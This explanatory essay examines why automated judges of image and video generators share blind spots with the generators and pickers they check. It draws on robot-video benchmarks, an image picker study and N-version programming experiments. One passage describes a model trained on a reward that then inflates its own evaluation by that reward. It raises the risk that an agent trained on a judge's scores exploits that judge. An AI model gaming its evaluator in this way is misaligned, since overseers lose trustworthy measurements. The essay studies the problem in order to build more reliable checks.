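For example, a cup slides away just before the gripper reaches it. At the best moment, Qwen3-VL-8B gives 20% for contact and 20% for unclear, so S is 30. If S ranks above only 10% of videos and Gemini's estimate ranks above 80%, the violation score is ½ × (0.8 + 0.9) = 0.85. If Gemini overlooks the slide and its estimate ranks above only 30%, the score falls to 0.60, because the tracking evidence makes up for only part of Gemini's mistake.

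### Agreement on the 761 videos

Yang and colleagues measure agreement with people by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty video gets a higher violation score than a randomly chosen fault-free one. Random scoring gives 0.5. The counts below are lower than 761 because the team excluded ambiguous videos and some to which a check did not apply.

| Law | What counts as a fault | Videos (with the fault) | RoboProbe | Gemini 4 Argon, 16 frames only |
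|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact fidelity | Object moves without being touched | 754 (311) | 0.892 | 0.780 |
| Object persistence | Object vanishes, appears or duplicates | 750 (177) | 0.956 | 0.912 |
| Solidity | One solid passes through another | 754 (154) | 0.885 | 0.759 |
| Robot deformation | Rigid part of the robot changes shape | 640 (480) | 0.859 | 0.776 |
| Object deformation | Rigid object changes shape or appearance | 683 (247) | 0.876 | 0.831 |

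The solidity check shows one reason for the gain. Yang and colleagues gave Gemini the same basic question with two different sets of frames, and its AUROC rose from 0.781 with evenly spaced frames to 0.894 with frames selected using the geometry, some of them cropped. These figures include 130 real recordings. Many of Gemini's earlier mistakes therefore came from the frames it was given, since a better view would not help a model that treated grippers passing through cups as possible. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from denser sampling, probably because extra frames help little if the critical contact takes up a small part of each one.

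For contact fidelity, the errors in the tracking evidence and in Gemini's estimate seem to differ. On 583 videos with both, the tracking-based score alone reached 0.803, Gemini alone 0.762, and the combined check 0.883. Two signals of that quality with independent errors would reach about 0.87 together, assuming normally distributed scores. This is good evidence that the errors overlap little, even though both methods rely on a vision-language model to decide whether contact occurred. One method uses close-ups of a few moments, and the other uses the whole scene.

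A screen usually checks one generator's output, so results within each generator matter most. When a test pools several generators, a judge scores higher if it detects that one of them is generally worse. Gemini's AUROC for contact was 0.780 across all the generated videos. Within single generators it ranged from 0.66 to 0.81 and was below 0.76 for four of the five, while RoboProbe's ranged from 0.80 to 0.92. The correlations in *RoboJudge* pool ten generators and may be inflated in the same way.

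Yang and colleagues also tested RoboJudge-9B, which leads on its makers' own benchmark. It averaged 0.669 over the five laws, below the general-purpose models Gemini 4 Argon (0.828) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.769), although its training had included videos from four of the five generators. The comparison is somewhat unfair because RoboJudge-9B gives one score for the whole video. If an object melts but the gripper touches it properly, a low score is right overall but wrong for contact.

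RoboProbe's lead also shrinks on MiraBench, a set of humanoid videos that another team graded. It scored 0.763 for contact against Gemini's 0.748, but only eight videos in that comparison were faulty. It led by 0.051 for solidity and 0.008 for object deformation.

### The cost of catching more faults

A screen needs a threshold, which an AUROC does not set. At the threshold that Yang and colleagues chose, the solidity check caught 92% of the labelled faults. The published rates imply that it flagged about 284 of the 754 generated videos, and that only half of those had the fault. It therefore rejected about 24% of the videos that people judged free of the fault.

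Each of the five checks also flagged between 8% and 18% of the real recordings. If their false alarms were independent, about 48% of real recordings would fail at least one check, so a developer who rejected every flagged video would lose nearly half of the good videos. Gemini with 16 frames raised fewer false alarms on real videos for three of the laws.

In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off when they trained judges to spot impossible events. Their test pairs 150 real videos with 150 generated ones that begin with the same frame. Before training, the open model LLaVA-NeXT accepted 98.7% of the real videos as plausible and caught 10% of the impossible ones. After training, it caught 84% of the impossible videos but accepted only 57.3% of the real ones.

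Even that gain may come partly from learning to recognise generated footage, since all the impossible videos were generated and all the plausible ones were real. That skill is useless for screening, where all the footage is generated. RoboProbe avoids this problem, because its advantage over Gemini remains when the real recordings are excluded.

Older commercial judges tended to be lenient in the same test. Motamed and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about every real video but correctly described the problem in only 41.3% of the impossible ones.

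### Ranking the generators

People often use judges to compare generators, which is easier than screening single videos because errors on individual videos can cancel out. The table shows, for each generator, the share of videos with a violation, averaged over the five laws.

| Generator | People | RoboProbe | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 28.1% | 31.0% | 33.7% |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 34.6% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
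| Cosmos 2.5 | 38.3% | 37.8% | 43.9% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 39.8% | 43.5% | 44.2% |
| Wan2.2 5B | 66.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

RoboProbe ranks the generators in exactly the same order as people do, including on the 130 tasks that all five generators shared. Gemini gets the same overall order in this table, so the perfect ranking is weak evidence that RoboProbe is the better judge. The two differ more clearly on solidity. On the shared tasks, RoboProbe's solidity ranking matched people's exactly, while Gemini's had a rank agreement of only 0.4, where 1 means the same order.

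The close match in the overall rates also hides large errors that offset each other. For ABot-PhysWorld, RoboProbe found solidity faults in 32.3% of videos, compared with 14.6% for people, and robot deformation in 50.8%, compared with 75.0%. Its average over all five laws was still within 0.1 points of the human average. A developer who used RoboProbe's separate rates to decide what to fix would work on the wrong problem.

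### What RoboProbe shares with judges and generators

RoboProbe relies on learned models as well as geometry. For four of its five laws, the score includes a vision-language model's assessment of the fault. For solidity, geometry selects the frames and Gemini supplies the whole score. Gemini also supplies half of each score for persistence, object deformation and contact, and Qwen3-VL-8B judges contact for the other half of the contact score. About a third of the labelled videos had no tracking evidence, so Gemini's estimate alone determined their order.

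Robot deformation is the only property that RoboProbe scores by measurement alone. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash help locate the parts of the arm, and a program then checks whether each part moved as a rigid body. But a learned model reconstructs the 3D positions from the video. If that model was trained mostly on real objects, it may reconstruct a slightly bent forearm as straight. This could be one reason RoboProbe finds fewer deformed robots than people do, though the choice of threshold could also explain it.

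The persistence check uses some parts that also appear in other judges. SigLIP, the CLIP-type encoder inside several vision-language models, helps identify the target object. If it confuses two similar mugs, the tracker may follow the wrong one. DINOv2 then links the object from frame to frame. It was trained without captions and has different weaknesses.

The clearest relation is between the generator Wan2.2 and Qwen3-VL-8B, both from Alibaba. This relation caused no obvious harm, since the contact check reached 0.885 on Wan's videos, in the middle of its range across the five generators. None of the five comes from Google, so these results do not test how Gemini performs in the checks when the generator is related to it. A developer who applied RoboProbe to Veo or Genie output would be relying on Gemini to judge videos from another Google model. Replacing Gemini with Claude on human-labelled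 Veo videos would show whether that makes a difference.

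## A vision-language picker checked by vision-language judges

A developer can often get better output from a generator without retraining it, by producing several candidates and having a model, called a picker, choose the best. Cosmos-Reason1 does this for videos from NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2. The picker filters out most of the mistakes it can detect, so the mistakes left in the chosen output are mostly ones it can't. If another model then judges that output and has the same blind spots, it will pass those mistakes too.

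*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured this on still images with human labels. The study compared picking with a more demanding remedy, further training by reinforcement learning, and its two automatic judges disagreed about which was better.

### Two ways to improve one image generator

The generator is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open text-to-image model. For each of 398 short prompts, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza", Bhatnagar compared two images:

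- The picked image. The original generator makes 16 images. InternVL3.5-8B, a vision-language model, answers yes or no to whether each one shows what the prompt describes, and the image with the highest probability of "yes" wins.
- The trained model's image. A version of the same generator with extra reinforcement learning makes a single image. Its reward during training was its GenEval score, which comes from an object detector and fixed rules.

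Two judges scored both images. One is Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that works much like the picker. It answers separate questions about each object, number, colour and position. The other, the detector judge, works much like the reward. It finds objects with OWLv2, which was not used in the training, and then applies GenEval's rules and CLIP-based colour classifier.

Three people who were not authors labelled the 796 images without knowing which model had made them. The two who did most of the labelling agreed on 98 of 100 images they both saw.

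| Judged by | Picked images correct | Trained model's images correct | Picked minus trained | Correct images passed (picked / trained) | Wrong images passed (picked / trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | -5.5 | | |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | -10.8 | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
| Vision-language judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |
| Both judges must pass | 58.0% | 68.1% | -10.1 | 77.9% / 87.4% | 11.0% / 7.3% |

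People put the picked images 5.5 points behind (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 10.3). The gap is about twice as large when measured by the detector judge and absent when measured by the vision-language judge.

### Each judge favours its own kind

The vision-language judge recognises correct images equally well from both sources, but it passes 41 of the 118 wrong images that InternVL picked and 18 of the 96 wrong images from the trained model. Bhatnagar's explanation is that InternVL chose each of its images over 15 others, so the wrong ones tend to contain errors that vision-language models overlook.

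The detector judge passes few wrong images, but it rejects 21% of the picker's correct images and only 10% of the trained model's. Reinforcement learning rewarded the trained model for images that a detector and a colour check could read, and the model seems to have learned to make them.

Ordinary mistakes that fall evenly on both sides would not produce this pattern. If a judge passes a share s of correct images and a share f of wrong ones, whatever their source, then:

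reported gap = (s − f) × true gap

Over both sources together, the vision-language judge has an s of 0.95 and an f of 0.28. A judge with those same rates on each source would have reported a gap of about 3.7 points. With the detector judge's rates, 0.85 and 0.12, the gap would have been about 4.0. Errors made at the same rates on both sources can shrink a gap but cannot widen it, and they cannot reverse it as long as s is larger than f. Uneven treatment of the sources therefore accounts for about four points of the vision-language judge's six-point error and all of the detector judge's error.

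Bhatnagar repeated the human check on a new random draw of images, with a plan fixed in advance. People scored the picked images 6.5 points below the trained model's, the detector judge scored them 10.3 points below, and the vision-language judge scored them 3.5 points above. The vision-language judge passed 40.9% of the wrong picked images and 6.7% of the trained model's wrong images. Raising its confidence threshold for a pass from 0.5 to 0.82 lowered the first figure only to 40.0%. The detector judge's exaggeration of the gap in this second check could have been chance, so its bias is less certain than the vision-language judge's leniency.

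### Changing the judge and the picker

InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL belong to different model families, but both contain a Qwen3 language model. To find out whether the leniency was specific to Qwen, Bhatnagar had two more judges score the same images. One, Idefics3-8B, comes from another group and uses a Llama 3.1 language model. The other, Qwen3-VL-32B, is four times the size of the main judge.

| Judge | Wrong picked images passed: first check | Second check | Trained model's wrong images passed: first check | Second check |
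|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.7% | 40.9% | 18.8% | 6.7% |
| Idefics3-8B | 32.2% | 35.7% | 17.7% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.1% | 35.7% | 14.6% | 7.9% |
| Detector judge | 13.6% | 16.5% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

Idefics3 passed three fewer wrong picked images than Qwen3-VL-8B in the first check and six fewer in the second, so the shared language model can account for only a small part of the leniency. This fits the finding that text models from different companies often make the same errors. Koyama and colleagues found that a panel of several multimodal models showed less family preference when scoring captions, but a panel of these three judges would probably still be lenient, because all three are.

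Bhatnagar also replaced InternVL as the picker with Gemma-3-12B and an older model, CLIP-FlanT5-XXL. Averaged over all possible sets of 16 images, the vision-language judge scored their choices 1.2 and 2.5 points below the trained model, whereas it had scored InternVL's 2.0 points above. Bhatnagar takes this as a sign that a judge is most likely to miss the mistakes of a picker similar to it, but the new pickers may simply have been worse. When both judges had to pass an image, the new pickers were 11.4 and 13.9 points behind the trained model, and InternVL was 9.3 points behind. For all three pickers, the result against the trained model was 10 to 11 points better with the vision-language judge alone than with both judges, so this comparison gives little support to the idea that Qwen is especially likely to miss InternVL's mistakes.

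The evidence that the detector judge favours a model trained on a related reward is better, because the bias grows as the judge becomes more closely related to that reward. Both the GenEval reward and the detector judge can score the 258 prompts about objects that GenEval covers. On these prompts in the first check, the picked images were 5.8 points behind by human judgment, 11.2 behind by the detector judge, and 15.9 behind by the GenEval reward, run as it was in training.

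Most of the detector judge's unevenness appears on prompts that mention colours, where it uses the same CLIP classifier as the reward. Bhatnagar replaced that classifier with SigLIP, which was trained by other people. The shortfall in correct picked images on colour prompts fell from 22.8 to 20.6 points in the first check and from 23.1 to 12.6 in the second, so the shared weights explain at most part of the bias. The rest may come from the method, which cuts out each detected object and names its colour. The trained model may have learned to produce colours that any such method can identify easily, though Bhatnagar did not test this.

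### Selection and layout as rival explanations

Another possible explanation is that the picked images are hard for every judge. If a scorer wrongly approves one bad image in ten, and the generator makes 16 bad images for a prompt it cannot handle, there is an 81% chance that the scorer will approve at least one. Searching through many images therefore finds the scorer's mistakes far more often than generating a single image does.

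In *Calibrate What You SHIP*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in systems that generate up to 16 images and release one only if it clears a threshold. They defined loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a second model's doubt that the image met each requirement of the prompt. With a loss budget of 0.30, a threshold fitted to individual images gave an average loss of 0.310 on the released images. Fitting the threshold to the images returned by the whole search gave 0.162, presumably by rejecting more images. However, Qwen2.5-VL selected the images and Qwen3-VL measured the loss. If Qwen3-VL is as lenient here as it was with InternVL's picks, the real losses are higher.

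Selection is not the whole explanation, because it should also make the detector judge pass many more of the wrong picked images. The detector judge passes only 4 points more in the first check and 10 in the second, compared with 16 and 34 for the vision-language judge. Selection also cannot explain why the detector judge rejects correct images. On 80 prompts that one person had labelled earlier, the two judges together passed 90% of the trained model's correct images, 83% of the correct picked images and 78% of correct images drawn at random from the original generator.

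Another explanation, that the vision-language judge has trouble judging position, fits its errors at least as well and doesn't depend on a picker or on models from the same family. On the 79 prompts that ask for a position, people found the trained model correct on 29 more images than the picker, but the judge gave it a lead of only 5. This 24-image gap equals the judge's whole error in the first check, where people put the trained model 22 images ahead over all 398 prompts and the judge put it 2 behind. In the second check, position prompts account for 23 of the 40 images in the judge's error.

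The original generator is bad at layouts. Someone who looked through eight of its images per prompt found a correct one for only 52% of the position prompts, while the trained model got 92% right with a single image. As a result, position prompts account for 40 of the 118 wrong images picked from the original generator, but only 11 of the trained model's 96 wrong images. If vision-language judges are weak on layout, as the tests with near-identical image pairs suggested, they will pass more wrong images from the original generator. The liquid scenes in the escape-rate example had the same problem.

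Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* that vision-language judges can understate the difference between two generators even when no picker has selected the images. People and several open models counted objects such as chairs and drawers in 2,280 unselected images from Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev. Every combination of judge and instructions shrank the gap that people saw, by 7.5 to 25.0 points. Errors at the same rate for both generators would produce some of that shrinkage. But when the team added a third generator, Z-Image, all four setups they tested ranked it and FLUX.2-dev in the opposite order from people, which requires error rates that differ between generators. The problem persisted in limited checks on newer models. GPT-5.5 matched the human count on only 60% of the clover images that people considered countable.

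To separate these explanations, a detector could pick from the same 16 images and people could label its choices. If the shared method explains the vision-language judge's leniency, that judge should catch more of the detector's wrong picks than of the vision-language picker's, and the detector judge should catch fewer. If layout explains it, the vision-language judge should miss wrong layouts whichever model picked them. Bhatnagar reports no such test. For now, the most likely cause of that leniency seems to be a mixture of selection and poor judgement of layouts, with the judge's similarity to the picker adding an unknown amount.

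### Requiring both kinds of judge to pass an image

Bhatnagar's original plan counted an image as correct only if both judges passed it. For comparing the two methods, this rule was hardly better than the detector judge alone, because it inherits that judge's tendency to reject correct images from the original generator. It would do better as a screen. Applied to the 398 picked images of the first check, the published rates give these counts:

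| Screen | Wrong images passed (of 118) | Correct images passed (of 280) | Wrong share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language judge | 41 | 266 | 13% |
| Detector judge | 16 | 221 | 7% |
| Both must pass | 13 | 218 | 6% |

Adding the detector to the vision-language judge catches 28 of the 41 wrong images that the judge misses, but also rejects 48 correct ones. Adding the vision-language judge to the detector catches only 3 of the detector's 16 misses. Thirteen wrong images pass both judges, compared with about 6 if their errors were independent, so the two tend to miss the same images even though they work differently. A few of the 13 may be labelling mistakes. Two checks can do better than independent ones if each is strong where the other is weak, but these two did not.

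A second vision-language model added little even when it helped choose the image. The detector judged InternVL's choices correct for 60.8% of prompts, Qwen3-VL's for 64.0%, and choices based on their combined scores for 64.7%. The trained model reached 70.4%.

### When agreement is a useful filter

A developer can keep only the decisions on which two judges agree, or on which one judge agrees with itself, instead of adding a different kind of judge. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, tested such filters on 300 prompts about everyday life in ten countries. Qwen3-VL-4B saw three or four images for each prompt and chose one. People had rated every image from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the prompt. Choosing at random scores 0.730 on average, and always choosing the highest-rated image scores 0.929. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 0.770, a gain of 0.039 over random choice.

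The judge chose the first image in 48.8% of its calls, compared with 27.8% expected by chance. Showing the same images in three different orders changed its choice on 59.7% of prompts. For a prompt about a family lunch in Chile, it always chose the first image, so the human rating of its choice was 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 depending on the order. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark of multimodal judges, found that sensitivity to order differs widely between models.

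Each filter below keeps some decisions and rejects the rest. With a good filter, the gain is large on the decisions it keeps and small or zero on those it rejects.

| Judge and filter | Prompts kept | Gain over random on kept prompts | Gain on rejected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B judge, same choice in all three orders | 121 | 0.141 | -0.030 |
| 4B judge, agrees with SmolVLM2-2.2B | 59 | -0.060 | 0.064 |
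| 4B judge, agrees with CLIP | 147 | 0.099 | -0.018 |
| 8B judge, same choice in all three orders | 171 | 0.118 | 0.068 |

Checking that the 4B judge picks the same image in all three orders works because a model that always takes the first image can never pass. SmolVLM2, a smaller vision-language model, also prefers early positions and does worse than random overall. When the two models agree, it is often because of the image's position, so filtering by agreement keeps bad decisions and discards good ones.

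CLIP scores each image separately, so image order cannot affect it, and its agreement with the 4B judge is informative. But a developer who has CLIP scores may not need the filter. On the 153 prompts where CLIP and the 4B judge disagree, CLIP's choices have a gain of about 0.04, while the judge's are slightly worse than random, so following CLIP on those prompts is better than discarding them.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the same order check mostly discards good decisions. This judge chooses the first image about as often as chance would predict, and its gain over all prompts is 0.097. The choices the check rejects still have a gain of 0.068, almost as much as CLIP achieves overall. Filtering by agreement with the 4B judge is no more useful, because the 8B judge's gain is about 0.1 whether or not the 4B judge agrees. A filter that works for one judge can therefore discard good decisions from its successor,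 and a developer can find this out only by having people also rate a sample of the rejected decisions.

Taking the majority choice over the three orders raised the 4B judge's gain from 0.039 to 0.065 without discarding any data, but took roughly three times the compute. Seo tested no judge larger than 8B, and added the CLIP and 8B comparisons after the main results.

### From pictures to worlds

Bhatnagar's prompts specify objects, numbers, colours and positions, which can all be checked in a single image. They do not test whether a mug keeps its colour when the camera turns away, whether a drawer opens before the gripper touches it, or whether water ends up where it should. A frame from a faulty world can therefore match its prompt perfectly. Bhatnagar does not test whether a detector catches what a vision-language model misses in such cases, although RoboProbe's tracking evidence did catch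 contact errors that a vision-language model missed.

Searching among videos could also be riskier than searching among pictures. A clip can go wrong at any moment, so all 16 candidates are more likely to be flawed, as often happened with layouts. The picker must still choose one, and it will choose the clip whose fault it detects least. A developer can let it reject the whole set, but the threshold for rejection needs to be calibrated on the clips that the search returns.

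In SIMA 2, Gemini's scores were used both to train the agent and to measure its improvement. The closest case among the image results is a model trained on the GenEval reward and then judged by it. The reward gave that model a lead almost three times as large as the one people saw. The comparison is loose because the GenEval reward is a detector with fixed rules, while Gemini is a vision-language model, and Bhatnagar did not train any model on a vision-language reward. Human labels for a few hundred of the same agent's attempts before training and a few hundred after would show whether Gemini's miss rate rises once an agent has trained on its scores.

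## What independent checking requires, from software written by separate teams

Engineers of safety-critical software dealt with shared errors long before anyone used an AI judge. A spare copy of a program doesn't protect against a programming mistake, because the copy contains the same mistake. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed that several teams write the same program separately, so that a computer could run all the versions on each input and use the majority's answer. They called this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions.

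If three versions of a program each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, such as whether the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another.

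Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each program's tests were different, because a common set would have filtered out faults that several programs shared. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had already been run on several million tests in the earlier experiment.

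Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence, and eight failed together on two inputs.

Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would have shared about 0.3 failures on average.

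Voting still cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for a group of three. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### The faults behind the joint failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults. Some were slips, such as typing y[i] instead of y[j]. The shared faults were more obscure. For example, four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their results differ in borderline cases.

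Another shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. This resembles the case of the language models that all learned the same wrong rule of thumb from different training runs.

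About half of the faults involved two or more programs. This may be because programmers often make the same mistakes, or because compilers and tests remove individual slips first and leave the mistakes that everyone finds hard to notice. If the second explanation is right, the proportion of shared faults rises as a program improves, much as an AI judge that filters out the errors it can detect leaves the ones that similar judges also miss.

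### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these criticisms in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis blamed the faults on a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of them before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than any from the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, although one of those experiments may have used unusually hard tests. They added that no controlled experiment had shown that a stricter process reduces joint failures.

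In the critics' own experiment at UCLA, which used six programs in six languages, the team found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson objected that this counts identical faults, while a voting system breaks down when programs fail on the same input for any reason. In their own experiment, many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The UCLA numbers are also consistent with the idea that testing misses shared faults. Of the 11 faults found after acceptance, 2 were an identical pair, compared with 2 of the 82 found earlier.

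A third objection was that two programs that fail on the same input can give different wrong answers, which a voter might detect. Knight and Leveson answered that a system with no majority has also failed, and that voting separately on each of the 241 outputs gave the same results. The objection is even weaker for AI screens. A judge can only pass or reject a clip, so two judges that miss the same defect always agree.

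The critics had a stronger case when they said that the problem was small and the programmers were students. But Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to that one problem from the start, and the UCLA programmers were students too. The best answer came from a NASA study in which students at four universities wrote 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's. The NASA team, which included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

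### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the students' specification to AI coding agents in 69 configurations, drawn from five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students (Knight and Leveson) | Coding agents (Ron and colleagues) |
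|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures per program, in a million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of three programs that vote | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed together less than four times as often as predicted, compared with ten times for the students' programs, yet voting helped the agents less. The count of joint failures doesn't show why, because it includes an input once whether 2 programs fail on it or 18. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, and the other 5,452 must then have failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than a typical single program.

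The reported number of joint failures, number of flawless groups and average are exactly what would result if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and one other pair failed together on 10 more. Ron and colleagues say that the failures come from a few recurring bugs, and they found strong overlaps between programs from different agents and in different languages.

They traced many of the joint failures to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson had used the same specification and concluded that none of the students' shared faults came from it. A generator and its judge also share a specification, since both usually read the same prompt, and an ambiguous prompt can mislead both.

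*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. With five programs voting, the average share of problems solved rose from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. For groups of programs written by a single model, the figure was below 30%. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt, so using different models is worthwhile even though their failures are still correlated.

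### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that joint failures are to be expected even if the teams never communicate. The argument has four steps:

1. Imagine all the programs that teams might write to a specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. This is the difficulty of the input.
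2. Two teams that work separately are like two independent draws from this population, so the chance that both programs fail on a particular x is θ(x) × θ(x).
3. The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs.
4. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how much the values differ from one another.

So:

joint failure rate = mean(θ)² + variance(θ)

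The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose each program has a 0.4 chance of failing on half the inputs and a 0.6 chance on the other half. Each program then fails half the time, but both fail together on 26% of inputs instead of 25%.

The gap is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, one program fails on 0.58% of inputs and two programs fail together on 0.37%. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only 0.0034%. When the first program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the chance that the second program also fails rises from 0.58% to 64%.

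Eckhardt and Lee also found that adding versions can make a voting system worse. If more than half of all possible programs fail on some input, a larger panel is more likely to contain a wrong majority. The liquid scenes from the escape-rate example show what this means for judges. Suppose a developer replaces a judge that passes 10% of ordinary defects and 70% of liquid defects with a panel of similar judges, made separately, and goes by the majority:

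| Judges | Ordinary defects passed | Liquid defects passed | Average miss rate over requests | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% | 16% | 3.95% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 78.4% | 10.4% | 4.05% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 83.7% | 9.1% | 4.22% |

The panel looks much better on a test set with the same mix of scenes as the requests, but more defects reach the training data.

### Versions with different weak spots

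Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams draw from one population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that have to use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). The chance that both programs fail on a given x is now θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and averaging over the inputs gives:

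joint failure rate = mean(θ_A) × mean(θ_B) + covariance(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent programs would.

Negative covariance is rare in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive covariance in the data from the 27 programs. They also report a negative one from an experiment in which researchers deliberately planted errors, but they call that case contrived. Even when the covariance is positive, two programs written with different methods have fewer joint failures than two written with the same method, as long as all the programs are equally reliable on average. If one method is much less reliable, a pair that mixes methods can have more joint failures than two programs written with the better method.

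### Choosing a judge for a particular generator

Replacing θ_A with the generator's defect rate and θ_B with the judge's miss rate gives the escape-rate formula. The formula explains why a judge with a higher average miss rate can still let fewer defects through. In the running example, 90% of requests are for ordinary scenes, which have a 5% defect rate, and 10% are for liquid scenes, which have a 50% defect rate.

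| | Judge weak on liquids | Judge strong on liquids |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defects passed | 10% | 30% |
| Liquid defects passed | 70% | 10% |
| Average miss rate over requests | 16% | 28% |
| Ordinary escapes per 1,000 requests | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Liquid escapes per 1,000 requests | 35 | 5 |
| Escape rate | 3.95% | 1.85% |

The judge that is strong on liquids has nearly twice the average miss rate of the other judge, but it lets through less than half as many defects because this generator is bad at liquids. If the generator's liquid defect rate fell below 15%, three times the ordinary rate, the other judge would become the better choice. A developer who improves a generator therefore needs to compare the judges again.

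Requiring both judges to pass a scene lowers the escape rate to 0.49%, if their verdicts are independent within each type of scene. Two separately made judges that are both strong on liquids would do slightly better, at 0.46%, so a mixed pair is not always best.

The analogy with programs has limits. Two versions of a program do the same job, and researchers can run either one on any input, whereas a judge can miss a defect only after the generator has made one. If two teams never talk, their programs fail independently on any given input. Nothing guarantees this for a judge, because it inspects the generator's own output. The comparison above is also fair only if both judges reject a similar share of sound scenes.

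### What would count as evidence of independence

A judge from a different company is worth trying, but that difference is not evidence that its errors are independent of the generator's. For example, the two programs that shared 323 failures came from universities on opposite sides of the United States.

Low agreement between two judges does not show that their errors are independent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips are defective. Two judges each reject 150 sound clips, with no overlap, and both pass the same 40 defective clips. They agree on 70% of all clips, barely more than the 67% expected by chance. All their disagreements are over sound clips, so the second judge catches none of the defects that the first one misses.

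A useful test therefore looks only at clips that people have labelled defective. Nogueira and colleagues give a simple statistic for two programs, which also works for two judges:

expected shared misses = (misses of judge 1 × misses of judge 2) / number of defects

If two judges miss 60 and 40 of 200 defects, independence predicts 12 shared misses, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, so 28 shared misses would be far more than expected by chance. This calculation assumes all defects are equally difficult, so it has to be done separately for each type of scene. If 100 of the defects involve liquids, and the judges miss 50 and 30 of those and 10 each of the other 100, the prediction rises to 16. The difficulty of liquids for both judges then explains 4 of the 16 misses above the original prediction. The other 12 remain unexplained and could mean that the judges share a narrower weakness,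 such as with transparent containers.

Testing whether a judge is independent of the generator takes more work, because only the generator's defects matter. Three kinds of evidence help.

People can test a judge by planting known defects in sound scenes, such as a liquid that stays in a tipped glass, and recording its miss rate for each type of scene. This shows whether the judge can detect that kind of defect at all, but not how well it will detect the generator's own defects, which may be subtler than anything a person thought to plant. Comparing miss rates on planted and generated defects is more informative with a second judge that has no known relation to the generator. If both judges miss 10% of planted liquid defects, but the unrelated judge misses 20% of the generator's own and the related judge misses 60%, subtlety alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

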